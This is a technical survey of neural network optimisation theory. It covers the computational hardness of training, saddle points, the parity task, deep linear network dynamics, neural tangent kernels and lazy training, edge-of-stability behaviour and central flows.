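Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, removed the adversarial wiring. Their networks have two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLUs, two outputs and every possible connection between neighbouring layers. Deciding whether such a network can fit the data with zero error is ∃ℝ-complete (in ∃ℝ, and as hard as any problem in it), even if the data contain only 13 different labels. With one output instead of two, the problem is in NP.

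A second output makes such a difference because of how ReLUs scale. Doubling a ReLU's incoming weights doubles its output. With a single output, one can therefore move the size of each unit's outgoing weight into its incoming weights and keep only the sign. If the signs and the examples on which each unit is active are fixed, the predictions are linear in the remaining weights, and finding those weights is a convex problem. The signs and activity patterns are therefore a short description of a solution that a computer can check. With two outputs, each unit has two outgoing weights, and rescaling removes only one of them. The other still multiplies the incoming weights, and products of unknowns make polynomial systems hard to solve. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that for some training sets of whole numbers, every exact fit has irrational weights.

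Computers, however, store weights with a limited number of digits. *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) shows that training a ReLU network to a given loss is NP-complete when the weights have limited length. This weakens a suggestion by Abrahamsen and colleagues that ∃ℝ-completeness explains why gradient methods beat the powerful general-purpose solvers that exist for NP-complete problems, because that explanation depends on exact real numbers.

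Doron-Arad and Mossel also find that the choice of non-linear function matters more than it does in the exact setting. If the hidden units compute a polynomial such as x², training becomes at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem, and even computing the sign of a single entry of the gradient is probably intractable. Each squaring doubles the number of digits, so thirty layers turn the number 2 into one with more than 300 million digits. ReLUs don't cause this growth, and backpropagation through them runs in polynomial time. Rounding every unit's output to a fixed number of digits makes backpropagation run in polynomial time for other functions too.

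It is not known whether ReLU networks of fixed size can, in general, be trained to the optimum in time polynomial in the amount of data. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where each hidden unit feeds at most one other unit. They also show how to replace any fixed-size ReLU network with another of the same depth that can represent everything the original could and that their algorithm can train to the optimum. Choosing the best size is a separate problem, and *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* proves that minimising the number of hidden units is NP-hard even with one input and one output.

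### Stationary points and saddles

Without convexity, gradient descent can still be guaranteed to reach a point where the gradient is small. If the curvature is at most M and η = 1/M, each step lowers the loss by at least |∇f|²/(2M), as in the last section. While the gradient is longer than ε, each step therefore lowers the loss by more than ε²/(2M). The loss cannot fall below zero, so a run that starts at loss L₀ can contain at most 2ML₀/ε² such steps. With M = 10 and L₀ = 8, the gradient's length falls to 0.1 or less within 16,000 steps, and to 0.01 or less within 1.6 million.

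This guarantees only a point where the loss is nearly flat, which could be the bottom, a saddle, or a bad local minimum like the one in the |x| example. Saddles are the smaller worry. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved that gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to a strict saddle, which is one where the loss curves downward in at least one direction. They assume that the loss is twice differentiable, which a ReLU network's is not, and that the learning rate is below 1/M, where M here limits both upward and downward curvature. In the two-weight model, a run that starts near the saddle and takes small steps ends there only if it starts exactly on the line b = −a, and a random start has zero probability of falling exactly on that line.

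The downward curvature is essential. The function y³ has a stationary point at y = 0, where the curvature is zero. Gradient descent from any small positive y converges to 0, even though the function is lower at negative y. The original theorem also did not cover saddles that form a continuous set, which are common in networks because doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's can leave the output unchanged. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers: Non-isolated Critical Points and Invariant Regions* (2016) extends the result to these.

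Even if gradient descent avoids saddles in the end, it can take a very long time to get past them. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) starts with the saddle x² − y² and η = ¼, where each step halves x and multiplies y by 1.5. From y = 0.001, a run needs 18 steps to get beyond y = 1. Suppose a second weight starts at 1 and halves at each of those steps, and the run then meets another saddle, where this weight has to grow. It needs 31 steps to get back to 1. A third weight that has been halving all along needs 84 steps at its own saddle, and a fourth needs 228. Du and colleagues built a smooth function with d saddles in a row, on which gradient descent from an ordinary random start takes a number of steps exponential in d.

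Adding a little random noise whenever the gradient becomes small solves this problem. The noise keeps the weights from ending up extremely close to the line that leads into the saddle, so each escape takes about as long as the last. Du and colleagues cite a theorem showing that this version finds a nearly flat point without strong downward curvature in about 1/ε² steps, multiplied by a factor that grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of weights. Random batches also add noise, but Lee and colleagues caution that this noise often doesn't cover all directions, which proofs of this kind require it to do.

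Could a cleverer algorithm find stationary points much faster? Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, give strong evidence that none can if the required precision is very high. They consider a smooth function on a bounded region, such as the unit square, and ask for any point where gradient descent would stop, meaning that the next step moves less than ε. Such a point always exists and is easy to check, so finding one cannot be NP-hard unless NP has a symmetry that most researchers doubt. The authors therefore compare the task with two other classes of problems whose solutions must exist:

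- PLS contains problems that one can solve by repeatedly moving to a better neighbour. With finitely many candidates this has to end, but perhaps only after exponentially many moves.
- PPAD contains problems that one can solve by following a path from a known start to its end, which may again be exponentially far away. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a game is the best-known case.

The problem of finding a point where gradient descent stops belongs to both classes and is as hard as any other problem in their overlap, even with only two variables. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore yield one for every problem in the overlap, which researchers consider unlikely.

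The theorem concerns how many steps it takes to gain extra digits of accuracy. For a strongly convex function, each further digit takes a fixed number of additional steps. Under the 1/ε² bound, each further digit multiplies the number of steps by 100, which is practical for three digits but not for fifty. Fearnley and colleagues note that their hardness proof needs an exponentially small ε, because at moderate precision gradient descent already solves the problem in polynomial time. Nobody trains a network until its gradient is zero to fifty digits, so the result has little bearing on ordinary training runs. However, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a local minimum for every function, and even checking whether a given point is a local minimum can be intractable.

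### A task without a useful slope

Gradient descent fails on some tasks for a reason unrelated to saddles or local minima. In the parity task, each input is a string of d bits, and the label depends on whether a fixed, hidden subset of the positions contains an odd or even number of ones. If the subset is the first and third positions, for example, 101 is even and 100 is odd.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network on this task with one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs, more than enough to represent any parity. Accuracy after a given number of steps fell as d increased, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing.

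If the two labels are written as +1 and −1, the part of the squared error's gradient that depends on the labels is an average over all inputs of the label times the slope of the prediction. This average measures how well the labels correlate with the slopes, which the current weights determine. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero and the 2ᵈ parities, treated as vectors, are perpendicular to each other. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared components of a vector along perpendicular directions add up to at most its squared length, so no vector can have a sizeable component along many parities. If G is the typical length of the prediction's slope, the gradient's variance from one secret subset to another is therefore at most G²/2ᵈ.

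At d = 30, the part of the gradient that carries information about the subset is therefore typically no longer than about G/33,000. An average over a batch of B examples has random error of about G/√B, so detecting the signal would take around a billion examples per step. A deeper or wider network does not help, because the bound holds for any model. A convex loss would not help either, since the bound also covers models that are linear in their weights. However, each example is one equation in 30 unknowns, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so school algebra usually recovers the subset from a little over 30 examples.

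The result assumes that the subset is random and unknown. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that suitable networks can learn the parity of all the bits, a case where the designer knows the subset in advance. The result also depends on averaging the gradient over examples. The gradient from a single example reveals that example's label, and *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent with small enough batches can learn parities in polynomial time if the network starts from carefully designed weights.

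### Networks that avoid these obstacles

In *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training*, Welper (2020) starts with any network and any algorithm that computes good weights for it, and designs a larger network that contains the first. The first training step copies the labels into some of the extra weights and disconnects the original network. The loss is then sloped so that each gradient step carries out one step of the algorithm. The last step reconnects the original network, which runs with the weights the algorithm found. If the algorithm is the school algebra for parities, gradient descent on the larger network solves the parity task.

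The extension needs fewer than 12 extra layers, and their width grows in proportion to the memory that the algorithm uses. But with layers of this width, the loss has to rise at some steps. If the loss must never rise, Welper's construction needs layers wide enough to list every possible state of the computation, and one could just as well store all the answers. He does not offer this as a practical method, but it shows that the update rule alone sets no limit on which weights training can find, because the architecture and the starting weights can contain an entire algorithm.

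Making the network wider is a less artificial way to avoid the problem. Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proved that if every hidden layer of a ReLU network has at least as many units as there are training examples, then from any setting of the weights there is a path to a loss arbitrarily close to the minimum along which the loss never increases. With twice that width, all the best solutions lie in one connected valley. For some related activation functions, a single wide layer is enough if the later layers get steadily narrower.

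Such a path exists even from the bad minimum in the |x| example, provided that the output weights, which were fixed at 1, can change too. Lowering the first unit's output weight to 0 while raising the second's to about 1.89 can keep the prediction at x = 1 correct throughout. The first unit is then disconnected, so its incoming weight can move from 0.47 to −1 without changing the loss. Raising its output weight from 0 to 1 then lowers the loss from ½ to 0. Gradient descent never takes this path, because all four slopes at the starting point are zero. Nguyen notes more generally that saddles or a bad start can still stop a run. The next section covers proofs that gradient descent itself succeeds in very wide networks. Language models are also far from meeting Nguyen's condition, since they train on trillions of tokens with layers of only thousands of units.

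The training problem for networks with one hidden layer has an exact convex version, which Pilanci and Ergen (2020) derive in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*. Each ReLU is active on some training examples and inactive on the others, and only finitely many such patterns are possible. Pilanci and Ergen list all the patterns and give each its own linear model, with constraints that keep the model consistent with its pattern. In the |x| example, one pattern is "active only at x = 1" and the other is "active only at x = −1". The solutions (1, −1) and (−1, 1) become the same point because the variables now belong to patterns rather than to interchangeable units. The predictions are linear in these variables, and weight decay becomes a convex penalty. If the original network has enough hidden units (one more than the number of examples always suffices), the two problems have the same minimum,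 and a simple formula converts the convex solution into network weights.

The drawback is the number of patterns, which can reach 2,000 for 1,000 examples with two input numbers each, and about 5 × 10²¹ with ten input numbers each. Pilanci and Ergen note that this exponential growth with the number of inputs is unavoidable unless P = NP. They also tried a random sample of patterns, and report that it often did better than backpropagation. The dual of their convex problem can in principle certify how far a network trained in the usual way is from the best possible loss, but checking such a certificate involves all the patterns.

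### Worst cases and ordinary training

A hardness theorem rules out an algorithm that is fast on every instance, but it doesn't establish how hard a typical instance is. The proofs above build their training sets by translating systems of equations into examples, which is not how people collect photographs or text. Bertschinger and colleagues point out that custom methods solve the art gallery problem well in practice, even though it is ∃ℝ-complete.

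Most of these theorems also concern an exact optimum, which practitioners do not need. They stop runs early, and weight decay keeps the weights away from the exact minimum. Abrahamsen and colleagues say they do not know whether it is also hard to get close to the lowest loss. The theorems assume a network fixed in advance, whereas practitioners change the width, the starting weights and the learning rate until a run works. Welper remarks that the question is then only whether they can find one network that trains well.

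The ∃ℝ results also depend on the network's size. If a network with one hidden layer has more hidden units than there are examples, some weights fit the data exactly unless two examples contradict each other, so the yes-or-no question behind those results becomes trivial. This doesn't help with language models, which have far more training examples than hidden units. These arguments remove a reason to expect training to fail, but none of them explains why it succeeds on the data people use.

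When the loss of a large network stops falling, the lack of a guarantee means its developers have no feasible general test of whether much better weights exist.

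## Simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly

For some simplified networks, a formula describes the whole training run. A neural network is non-linear in its input, because of functions such as ReLU, and in its weights, because each layer's weights multiply the output of the layer before. Removing either non-linearity can make training exactly solvable. Simon and colleagues treat both simplifications as sources of intuition for real networks, much as physicists use the hydrogen atom.

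### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no non-linear functions between them. The two-weight model of the first section is the smallest example. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved it for the loss ½(s − ab)², where s is the strength of the relationship that the network has to learn. They used gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the learning rate goes to zero. Time is then the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so one unit of time corresponds to 100 steps at η = 0.01. The weights change at the rates

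da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Writing u for the product ab, the product rule gives du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If the two weights start equal they stay equal, a² + b² is 2u, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While u is tiny, it grows in proportion to its own size, so for a long time almost nothing seems to happen. It then rises quickly and levels off as it approaches s. The time it takes to get from u₀ to u₁ is

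t = (1/2s) ln[u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁))]

Starting from u₀ = 0.001, a component of strength 1 reaches half its final value at time 3.5, while a component of strength 0.1 takes until time 23.

| Time | Strength 1: share of final value | Strength 0.1: share of final value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.5% |
| 3.5 | 52% | 2% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% |
| 10 | 100% | 7% |
| 23 | 100% | 50% |
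| 40 | 100% | 97% |

A larger linear network can contain many such components. Suppose the correct map from two inputs to two outputs is the matrix with rows (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55). This matrix is the sum of a pattern of strength 1, which acts on the sum of the inputs, and a pattern of strength 0.1, which acts on their difference. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the starting weights line up with the patterns, each pattern has its own a and b, and the pairs do not interact. At time 5, the network has nearly learned the first pattern but has barely started learning the second, so it responds to the input (1, 0) with about 0.48 at both outputs instead of the correct 0.55 and 0.45.

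Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 items whose features came from a branching tree, like a family tree of species. Linear networks that started from small random weights, without the special alignment, followed the predicted curves reasonably well. So did a network with a non-linear function (tanh, an S-shaped curve), though Saxe and colleagues warn that this agreement is "likely to be problem dependent".

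Training has plateaus, sudden gains and a fixed order of learning, even though the update rule is smooth and never changes and the model has no non-linear functions. This happens because the model multiplies weights by other weights. Rawal and DeWeese (2026) point out in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* that the order also affects the result, because a component that has not emerged when training stops is missing from the finished model.

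The plateaus occur near saddles. If the network has learned the strong pattern and the weights for the weak one are zero, every slope is zero, but the loss falls as soon as those weights move away from zero together. Saxe and colleagues cite an older result that every local minimum in these networks is global and all other flat points are saddles, so although the loss is non-convex, training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution.

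### Why the starting weights matter

The two rates above also imply that a² and b² change equally fast, so a² − b² stays constant. This constant determines where a run ends. In the first section, a run from a = 1, b = 2 towards ab = 3 ended near a = 1.37, b = 2.18. If a² − b² had stayed at its initial value of −3, the run would have ended near a = 1.36, b = 2.20. The values differ slightly because the run took finite steps, and the law holds exactly only in continuous time, as Peyré (2026) notes in *Mean field conservation laws*.

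The conserved quantity a² − b² also gives a proof of convergence. Since a² + b² is never smaller than the absolute value of a² − b², the equation for du/dt implies that the error s − u shrinks exponentially from this start, at a rate of at least 3. Strongly convex problems have the same kind of guarantee, although this problem is not convex. The proof does not work when a² − b² is zero. For example, a start with b = −a converges to the saddle when s is positive. *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) uses conserved quantities of this kind to prove exponential convergence for two-layer linear networks with many units.

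Adding layers lengthens the first plateau. In a chain of equal weights that all start at 0.01 and whose product should become 1, each weight reaches 0.5 after about 4 units of time if there are two weights, 98 if there are three, and 5,000 if there are four. With three or more weights, the loss has no curvature at the origin, so the last section's theorem on avoiding strict saddles doesn't apply there.

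Rawal and DeWeese prove that deep networks with smooth non-linear functions follow the same pattern, except that the number of layers with small starting weights matters, not the total depth. The time also depends on the average product of target and input, and their theory requires this average to be nonzero, which excludes most parity tasks. They also found that the lesson from linear networks does not fully carry over to networks with a single output, where the features of a target start to grow together as they leave this first plateau, rather than one after another, in proportions that the data determine in advance.

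### Very wide networks

The opposite simplification keeps the non-linear response to the input and makes the output linear in the weights. As long as the weights w stay close to their random starting values w₀, the output for an input x is approximately

f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

The gradient here contains the slope of the output, rather than the loss, with respect to each weight. These slopes serve as fixed features, as in the kernel methods described earlier, and the squared error is convex in w.

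A small gradient step on one example, with input x′ and target y′, changes the prediction for another input x by approximately η K(x, x′)(y′ − f(x′)), where

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named K the neural tangent kernel. K measures how strongly training on x′ affects the prediction for x.

In the two-weight model, K is (a² + b²)xx′. It triples as both weights grow from 1 to 1.73, so the linear approximation is poor. A wider model has m hidden units, each with its own pair of random weights of typical size 1, and divides the sum of their outputs by √m. With 10,000 units, each weight needs to move by only about 0.01 to add 2 to the number that multiplies x, because the small changes add up across units. K changes by less than 0.1%.

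Jacot and colleagues proved this for deep networks with smooth non-linear functions. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, K approaches a fixed formula that depends only on the depth, the non-linear function and the scale of the random weights, and it stays constant during training. In their experiments, K grew visibly over 200 steps in a network with 500 units per layer, but hardly changed with 10,000 units per layer.

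If K is constant, the error on the training set splits into components that each shrink like e^(−λt), where λ is an eigenvalue of the matrix of K values for all pairs of training examples. On a sample of 512 handwritten digits, the largest eigenvalue was 42 times the second largest. Some components therefore shrink much more slowly than others, as in deep linear networks, but every component shrinks at its full rate from the start, so there is no plateau.

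### Proofs that wide networks fit their training data

An infinitely wide network is only an idealisation. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved convergence for a finite one with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, of which they trained the incoming weights. Let H be the table of K for the n training examples. For inputs of length 1, its entries approach a formula as the width grows, which *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives as

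Hᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ (π − arccos(xᵢ·xⱼ)) / 2π

For two inputs at an angle of 60°, the diagonal entries are 1/2, the other two are 1/6, and the eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3. At an angle of 10°, the smaller eigenvalue falls to 0.035, so the network takes much longer to learn different targets for two similar inputs. If no two inputs are parallel, the smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, is positive, and by the theorem the squared error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t).

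The proof has to show that H stays close to its starting value, and it does so with three facts that support one another:

- While H is close to its starting value, the error shrinks exponentially.
- If the error shrinks exponentially, the weights can travel only a limited distance in total, and each unit's share of it gets smaller as the width grows.
- If each unit's weights barely move, few units switch on or off for any training example, so H barely changes.

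None of the three can be the first to fail, because the other two hold until then and rule the failure out, so the argument is not circular.

*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) extended the result to stochastic gradient descent and to deep networks, including the convolutional networks common in image recognition. It showed that the loss is almost convex in a neighbourhood of the random starting point, and that gradient descent succeeds because this neighbourhood is large enough for it to reach a solution without leaving it.

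The required widths are very large. The proof by Du and colleagues requires a width of the order of n⁶/λ₀⁴, and for 1,000 examples n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸. Allen-Zhu and colleagues concede that their bounds are "quite large" and may not apply in practice. Noy, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the requirement to the square of the number of examples, multiplied by the depth, which is still millions of units per layer for 1,000 examples.

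The theorem of Du and colleagues holds even if the targets are chosen at random, so here too a guarantee of zero training loss implies nothing about accuracy on new data.

### Lazy and rich training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called training "lazy" when the weights barely move, and argued that the real cause is the scale of the output. To make training lazy, they subtract the network's initial output, multiply the rest by a number α, and divide the loss by α². This works even for the two-weight model. If the weights start at a = b = 1, the rescaled output is α(ab − 1)x. To reach a target of 2x, the product ab has to rise to 3 when α = 1, but only to 1.02 when α = 100. In the second case, each weight moves by 1% and K changes by 2%.

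The effect is easy to see when a second network (the "teacher") supplies the targets. Simon and colleagues reproduced one of these experiments with a teacher that had three hidden units and a student that had 200. At α = 0.1, in the "rich" regime, the student's weights grew and turned towards the teacher's three directions. At α = 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved. In a related experiment with 100 input numbers, Chizat and colleagues found that lazier training gave worse predictions on new data.

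They then trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with α between 1 and 10⁷. Test accuracy dropped as α rose and then levelled off. For a second comparison they used wider networks, to give the lazy regime a better chance:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
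| Wide ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Random features, a linear method | not given | 84.2% |

The lazy networks did not fit their training data, although their problem was nearly convex. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, which also slowed gradient descent in the narrow valley of the second section. Part of the gap may therefore reflect slow optimisation rather than worse features. They also cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%, much better but still well below the standard networks. This evidence seems to support their conclusion that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks.

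A more basic objection is that the features in the lazy limit are the slopes at the random start, so the data have no influence on them. According to Simon and colleagues, researchers disagree about how to define feature learning, but all agree that the activations of hidden units must at least change, and in this limit they do not. The lazy limit therefore leaves out the result that made backpropagation famous, which is that hidden units come to represent features of the task.

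Width alone does not make training lazy. If the model with 10,000 pairs of weights divides its output by m instead of √m, the weights have to change by about as much as their own size. Raising the factor that multiplies x from 0 to 2 then makes K grow by a factor of 2.2. Theorists now use division by m to study feature learning in infinitely wide networks. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models stay close to their linear approximation during fine-tuning, so the lazy limit may still be useful there.

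### Models that keep both kinds of non-linearity

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe networks with one hidden layer that start with very small weights. A hidden unit with tiny weights has almost no effect on the output, so at first the units do not influence one another. Each slowly turns towards whatever correlates best with the current error. The first unit to reach an appreciable size causes a sudden drop in the loss. The active units then settle, which changes the error, and the remaining units repeat the process with the new error.

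One can compute the order, time and size of the drops from this picture, and the predictions matched experiments on several architectures. Kunin and colleagues also applied it to addition on a clock face (modular addition), which is discussed again in the section on taking trained networks apart. For this task, a network whose hidden units square their input learns waves of different frequencies, starting with those that have the largest coefficients in the data. So far they have proved that the method agrees with gradient flow only for one simple kind of linear network.

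Many sudden gains can also add up to a smooth curve. Suppose a task has many features, and feature j has strength j⁻ᵖ. In deep linear networks, the time to learn a feature is roughly proportional to one over its strength, so after time t the network has learned about the first t^(1/p) features. The remaining loss is the sum of the squared strengths of the other features, which is proportional to t^((1−2p)/p). At p = 1, doubling the training time halves the loss. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) derives the same exponent for networks whose hidden units square their input. In simulations with ReLUs, the loss followed nearly the same law after an initial drop.

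### A loss with no bad minima that is still hard to descend

The absence of bad local minima does not make training easy. Peyré (2026), in *Training (very) deep ResNets*, presents an example that he credits to Raphaël Barboni. A residual network, or ResNet, adds a correction to its input at every layer instead of replacing the input. In a simple linear version with L layers, every layer adds the same rotated and rescaled copy of its input, divided by L. A complex number z can represent the rotation and rescaling, so the whole network multiplies its input by

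(1 + z/L)ᴸ

The loss is the squared distance between this factor and a nonzero target factor. The equation for a perfect fit has L solutions, so a network with eight layers has eight global minima. The only other stationary point is a saddle at z = −L, where every layer cancels its input and the output is zero.

The saddle gets flatter with depth because the factor near it is a small number raised to the power L. Halfway between the saddle and z = 0, where 1 + z/L is ½, the factor is 0.004 with eight layers and about 10⁻¹⁵ with fifty. If the target factor is 1, the slope of the loss there is about 0.016 with eight layers and 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ with fifty. With fifty layers, gradient descent would barely move from this point, even though the loss decreases all the way from there to a minimum.

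A run that starts at z = 0, where the network passes its input through unchanged, begins far from the saddle and need not come near it. *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* also proves that deep linear residual networks with separate weights in each layer can converge at a rate that does not worsen with depth. But the theorem assumes that the conserved quantities stay away from zero on average and the network's overall map stays bounded throughout the run.

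### From solvable models to large ones

Solvable models can be used to prove that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an effect. In deep linear networks, for example, performance can improve suddenly without any change in the data, the update rule or the learning rate. A sudden gain in a language model is therefore not by itself evidence of a special cause. Nor is it evidence that the mechanism is the one found in deep linear networks, since other mechanisms can produce similar curves.

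The convergence proofs for wide networks are a warning that a correct theorem about training may not explain why deep learning works. They show that a wide network can reach zero training loss while staying close to its random start, which for a time looked like a possible explanation. An experiment that varied α later showed that the networks with good accuracy were far from the lazy regime.

The deep linear mechanism allows similar tests. Making the starting product u₀ a thousand times smaller should delay the emergence of a component of strength 1 by 3.5 units of time, and that of a component of strength 0.1 by 35 units. Researchers can shrink a real network's starting weights and check whether its abilities are delayed in these proportions. Models that are non-linear in both data and weights each cover only part of what real networks do, and Simon and colleagues write that "no unified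 framework has emerged".

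## Experiments on the path gradient descent takes

Many of the formulas in the last section describe gradient flow, where the steps are infinitely small, but in practice the steps are large. On a quadratic, gradient descent converges only if the sharpness (the largest curvature in any direction) stays below 2/η, and the standard convergence proofs for other functions assume the same bound. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness of neural networks during training and found that it usually climbs to 2/η and stays there.

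### Sharpness that climbs to the limit

Cohen and colleagues used full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from all the training examples, so random batches could not affect the results. One network had two hidden layers of 200 units and trained on 5,000 of the CIFAR-10 photographs. At η = 2/600, the limit on the sharpness is 600. Apart from a brief dip at the start, the sharpness rose until the network classified 99% of the images correctly, but stayed below the limit. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

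At η = 0.01 the limit is 200, and the sharpness crossed it partway through the run. The weights then began to jump back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, as they would on a quadratic that is too steep for the learning rate. About 215 steps later the loss spiked. On a quadratic the run would have diverged, but here the loss came back down. It kept falling over the long run, with many short rises, while the sharpness hovered at 200 or slightly above, a regime called the "edge of stability".

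Cohen showed a close-up of one training run in his lecture of May 2026. The network was a vision transformer, an image network with the same basic architecture as a language model. It was trained on CIFAR-10 at η = 0.02, so the limit on sharpness was 100. Around step 1,700, with the sharpness above 100, the oscillations grew and the loss went up. Then the sharpness dropped below 100, the oscillations shrank and the loss came down. When Cohen trained the same network at η = 0.01, the sharpness settled around 200.

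The learning rate therefore seems to set the sharpness, with larger steps keeping it lower. A further experiment from 2021 supports this. When the experimenters cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run, the sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped only at the new limit.

The pattern held for eleven small networks with different layers and non-linear functions, for a transformer trained on text, and for deep linear networks. Momentum raises the limit on quadratics to (2 + 2β)/η, and the sharpness of networks trained with it settled at that value. The one regular exception is that, with the loss used for language models, the sharpness typically falls at the end of training, when the network gives the correct answers high probability.

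### The conflict with textbook theory

At the edge of stability, the sharpness is often above 2/η and many steps raise the loss. The textbook proofs assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η and conclude that every step lowers the loss, so neither their assumption nor their conclusion holds there.

In principle, a smaller η could keep the sharpness below the limit, but training would take much longer. Cohen and colleagues closely approximated gradient flow for a VGG network on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, and the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Keeping it below the limit throughout would require an η under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, which leads to the edge of stability, training took 329 steps. They also tried resetting η at every step to one over the current sharpness, as textbooks often recommend. This did much worse than keeping η fixed at one over the initial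 sharpness, even though the fixed rate often raised the loss.

These results also limit what the solvable models can explain. Many, but not all, of the networks followed gradient flow closely until the sharpness reached 2/η, and then took a different path. A formula derived from gradient flow may therefore be accurate early in a run and wrong later. Infinitely wide networks in the lazy regime do not show this behaviour, because their curvature hardly changes during training.

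### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why such runs do not diverge, using one more term of the Taylor expansion than textbook analyses do.

Let w be a point on the floor of a valley, u the sharpest direction there (a vector of length 1), and S(w) the sharpness. Suppose that oscillation has carried the weights a distance x up one side, to w + xu. The loss at that point is approximately

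L(w) + x u·∇L(w) + ½x²S(w)

To find the gradient at w + xu, one asks how this expression changes as w moves. The first term gives ∇L(w). The second gives xS(w)u, because the gradient changes at the rate S along the sharpest direction. The third gives ½x²∇S(w). Altogether,

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xS(w)u + ½x²∇S(w)

The middle term pushes the weights back across the valley and causes the oscillation. This term's effects largely cancel because x changes sign at every step. The last term contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. A step against the gradient therefore includes a small step against ∇S, which lowers the sharpness and grows with the size of the oscillation.

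A loss with two weights is enough to produce the whole cycle. The following one adapts an example from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*:

½yx² − 0.02y + 0.1

The curvature along x is y, so y is close to the sharpness while x is small. The slopes are xy and ½x² − 0.02. With η = 1 the limit is 2, and a run from x = 0.1, y = 2 goes like this:

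| Step | x | y (roughly the sharpness) | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.100 | 2.000 | 0.070 |
| 1 | −0.100 | 2.015 | 0.070 |
| 11 | −0.207 | 2.128 | 0.103 |
| 18 | 0.372 | 1.958 | 0.196 |
| 23 | −0.190 | 1.807 | 0.096 |
| 30 | 0.053 | 1.896 | 0.065 |

At first the term −0.02y makes the sharpness, y, rise. When y passes 2, the oscillation in x grows. Once |x| exceeds 0.2, ½x² exceeds 0.02 and y starts to fall. The oscillation keeps growing until y is back below 2, then dies away, and y begins to rise again.

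In general, ordinary descent raises the sharpness at the rate α = −∇L·∇S. If β is the squared length of ∇S, the two effects balance when x² = 2α/β. In the example, α is 0.02 and β is 1, so x = ±0.2. The example keeps cycling around this balance, but in the networks that Damian and colleagues tested, the oscillations approached it after a few cycles. Berthier reproduces this damping by adding a small x³ term to the loss.

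Damian and colleagues also proved that, for a limited number of steps, gradient descent stays close to the path it would take if the weights were moved after every step to the nearest suitable point with sharpness at most 2/η. The theorem assumes that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one direction is near the limit. In tests on three small networks, gradient descent stayed near this constrained path throughout training, while gradient flow drifted steadily away. The theorem does not apply when several directions are at the limit, which is common later in training, and the motion in those cases looked much more chaotic.

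### Central flows

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, gave up predicting each jump and asked only for the average path. If x averages to zero, the middle term of the expansion drops out. With σ² for the average of x², the averaged weights follow

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

This equation is the central flow for one oscillating direction. The remaining unknown is σ². Experiments show that the sharpness stays near 2/η, so the authors choose the one value that keeps it exactly there:

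σ² = −2∇L(w)·∇S(w)/|∇S(w)|²

In the two-weight example, σ² is 0.04, the square of the balanced oscillation, and y stays at 2. When the sharpness is below the limit, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow. A more general version replaces σ² with a matrix to cover any number of oscillating directions.

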